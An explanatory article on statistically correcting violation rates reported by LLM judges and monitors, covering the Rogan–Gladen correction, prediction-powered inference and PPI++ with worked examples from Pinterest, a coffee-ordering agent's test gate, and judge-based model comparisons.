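p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) · θ

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

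θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose 0.1% of a million posts break a rule. That makes 1,000 violations and 999,000 harmless posts. A judge with 90% sensitivity catches 900 of the violations. If its false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, it also flags 999 harmless posts. The program correctly counts 1,899 flagged posts and reports a rate of about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged posts are harmless, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of harmless posts. The correction recovers the true rate:

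(0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001

The judge overstates the problem when violations are rare and understates it when they are common. With these error rates, false alarms and missed violations cancel out when about 1% of posts break the rule. If 10% of posts broke it, the judge would report about 9.1%.

An uncorrected rate also makes changes look smaller. If the true rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the reported rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of only 47%. A change in the judge can look like a change in the posts. If a new version of the judge had a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, the reported rate would rise to 0.24% even if violations were no more common.

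### Measuring rule-breaking content at Pinterest

The rates in this example are illustrative and come from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The paper describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential.

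Every day, the system draws a random sample of posts, and a language model labels whether each one breaks a given rule. Violations are rare, so the system is more likely to pick posts with many views or posts that other software rates as risky. It corrects for this when it calculates the rate. If one of two equally popular posts was ten times as likely to be picked, it counts for a tenth as much. Favouring risky posts raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, which makes the estimate more precise for the same number of labels.

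Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate, or when the difference between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. In the example above, the false-alarm rate is more than half of the reported rate, so Pinterest would apply the correction.

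The correction requires a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which takes a lot of checking when violations are rare. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless posts and find that the judge flagged 10 of them, a rate of 0.1%. The judge's long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Putting those two values into the formula gives corrected rates of about 0.16% and 0.01%, so the true rate is still very uncertain. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 10% of its true value would take nearly 400,000 harmless posts.

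Those posts also have to be representative. If the judge makes more mistakes on popular or risky content, a conveniently chosen test set will give the wrong error rates. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random subset of the same daily sample.

Replacing the judge can change the error rates substantially. On one of Pinterest's policies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a sensitivity 14 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it. If Pinterest switched from Claude to Gemini without correcting for the difference, violations would appear to rise suddenly. The human labels aren't perfect either, as a majority vote of three reviewers was more accurate than one reviewer.

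### A gate that reported no failures

False alarms were the main concern in the Pinterest example, but *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system with the opposite problem, missed faults. In this system, an AI agent takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. After each test conversation, a judge scores the agent on whether it understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The judge can also describe a suspected bug in a note. A separate automatic gate then passes or fails the conversation.

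People who read the transcripts from one batch found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. Across all batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the judge recognises defects, because the gate doesn't use the judge's scores. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't answer or breaks one of a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate passed every one.

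The scoring categories were also too narrow. None suited problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes about such problems under brand tone. In one conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge filed this under brand tone too, although whether confirming the order was safe depended on what was already in the cart.

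Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects defects but the system does not act on them. This may overstate the judge's accuracy, because a program sorted its notes by keyword and nobody checked whether they were right. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, for a combined total of 16 different conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its 220 conversations. If the two sets of conversations are similar, most of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them to the gate would replace many missed defects with many false failures.

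A program generated the conversations, and it produced more of the difficult kinds than real customers would. The gate might catch a larger share of problems in ordinary use.

### Why a reported rate of zero can't be corrected

When a judge or gate misses most problems but flags some, the Rogan–Gladen correction can roughly estimate the undercount. If a gate reports a 10% failure rate, catches 20% of bad conversations and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 0.10/0.20 = 50%. If the gate also fails 5% of good conversations, the true rate is 0.05/0.15 ≈ 33%. These figures are only illustrative for the ordering agent, because its "one in five" is a share of recurring problems, while the formula needs the share of bad conversations caught, and nobody measured the gate's false-alarm rate.

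The formula doesn't help if the gate reports zero. With a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms, the correction multiplies the reported rate by five, which still gives zero. With any false alarms, the corrected rate is negative. But people had confirmed 23 defects in those conversations.

A count of zero can be informative. If a gate caught 20% of bad conversations, and 15% of conversations were bad, it would be expected to flag about three in 100. The chance of it flagging none of the 100 would be only about 5%, so a zero would suggest that the true rate was below 15%. But the ordering agent's gate couldn't fail a conversation for poor quality, so its sensitivity to most of these defects was zero by design. It would have reported zero whether 1% or 90% of conversations had them. Only checking some of the conversations another way could distinguish between those rates.

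### Correcting a total with a sample that people have checked

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a total, and it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of cases, and the average difference between the judge's verdicts and theirs is subtracted from the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases − (judge's rate on checked cases − people's rate on checked cases)

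In Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a version called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

corrected rate = people's rate on checked cases + λ · (judge's rate on unchecked cases − judge's rate on checked cases)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's.

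Suppose a monitor flags 6.0% of 100,000 transcripts. People check another 1,000 chosen at random and find 40 violations. The monitor flagged 30 of these and 28 harmless transcripts, so its rate on the checked transcripts is 5.8%. Its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity about 97%. Chen and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| Method | Estimated share of violations | 95% margin, in percentage points |
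|---|---|---|
| Monitor's total, uncorrected | 6.0% | ±0.1 |
| People's 1,000 labels alone | 4.0% | ±1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.3% | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.2% | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.5) | 4.1% | ±1.0 |

The uncorrected total has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is probably about two points too high. The margin covers only chance variation between sets of transcripts, not the monitor's mistakes.

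In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the monitor. It uses the human labels to measure the monitor's mistakes, but does not directly use the human count of 40 violations in 1,000 transcripts. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when there is plenty of data.

Ordinary prediction-powered inference doesn't give a smaller margin of error than the human labels alone here either, because the monitor was wrong about 38 of the 1,000 transcripts, nearly as many as there were violations. PPI++ gives the monitor's verdicts half the weight and gets a somewhat smaller margin than the labels alone. People would have to label about 570 more transcripts to get the same improvement without the monitor, so whether it is worth using for this purpose depends on how much those labels would cost.

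These corrections all assume that people check a random sample of transcripts. Many companies instead have people review only those a monitor has flagged, which shows how many flags are false alarms but not how many violations the monitor missed. Even a small random sample of unflagged transcripts would provide some evidence about the missed violations.

### When corrections become unstable

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags violations and harmless cases at the same rate. The correction therefore multiplies any error in the reported rate by 1/J. An error of one percentage point becomes about 1.1 points when J is 0.9 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

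Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can turn out when comparing two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The true answers were known, so Fiedler could check each method's estimate. This table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

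| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's verdicts made it look much worse. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19, which excluded the correct ranking.

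Using the same error rates for both models saves labelling, but it works only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful.

No correction is fully reliable when the judge is this poor. PPI++ got the direction right because it doesn't divide by J. As J approaches zero, the best λ also approaches zero, and the method falls back on the human labels. But its estimate for biology was three times too large, and its interval (+6 to +24) just missed the true difference.

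A company could easily make the same mistake when it replaces an agent. Suppose it measured its monitor's error rates on the old agent's transcripts and uses them to correct both agents' totals. If the new agent describes its actions differently, the monitor may miss more of its violations, and the new agent will look safer than it is. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model being compared, along with the difference in J. In maths, however, the shared correction gave a wrong result with high apparent certainty even though that difference wasn't clearly distinguishable from zero, so finding no clear difference in J doesn't prove that sharing the error rates is safe.

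A correction based on few human labels is also unstable. If a judge catches 7 of 10 known violations, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If it raises no false alarms, the highest corrected rate consistent with that range would be nearly three times the lowest.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by estimating the prevalence and the judge's error rates together. They allow only error rates that are plausible given the human labels, which can bias the result slightly but makes extreme estimates less likely. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. These figures correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in typical error, so the method is useful but can't replace more human labels.

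### How often such failures happen

The VA case became public because a source gave internal documents to a reporter, according to *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. If the tool had read every value correctly, the reporter would have had much less to report. AI tools in published cases are therefore more likely to have failed seriously than AI tools chosen at random.

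Even in the VA case, the error rate is unclear. The VA said it had 76,000 contracts, Lavingia said 90,000, and ProPublica's account doesn't give the number the tool read. The 1,100 contracts would be about 1.4% of 76,000, but about half of the roughly 2,000 the tool flagged. ProPublica also didn't establish that all 1,100 values were wrong.

Case reports are much better at showing how a failure happens than how common it is. The VA case shows that a model can give the same false value for many records, and that a verdict can follow even when the model has found no information. A company can test its own overseer for both problems without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

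To find out how often its overseer reports a wrong figure, the company would have to check a random sample of the figures against the original records. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. That result would apply only to the overseer and the kind of records it had tested.
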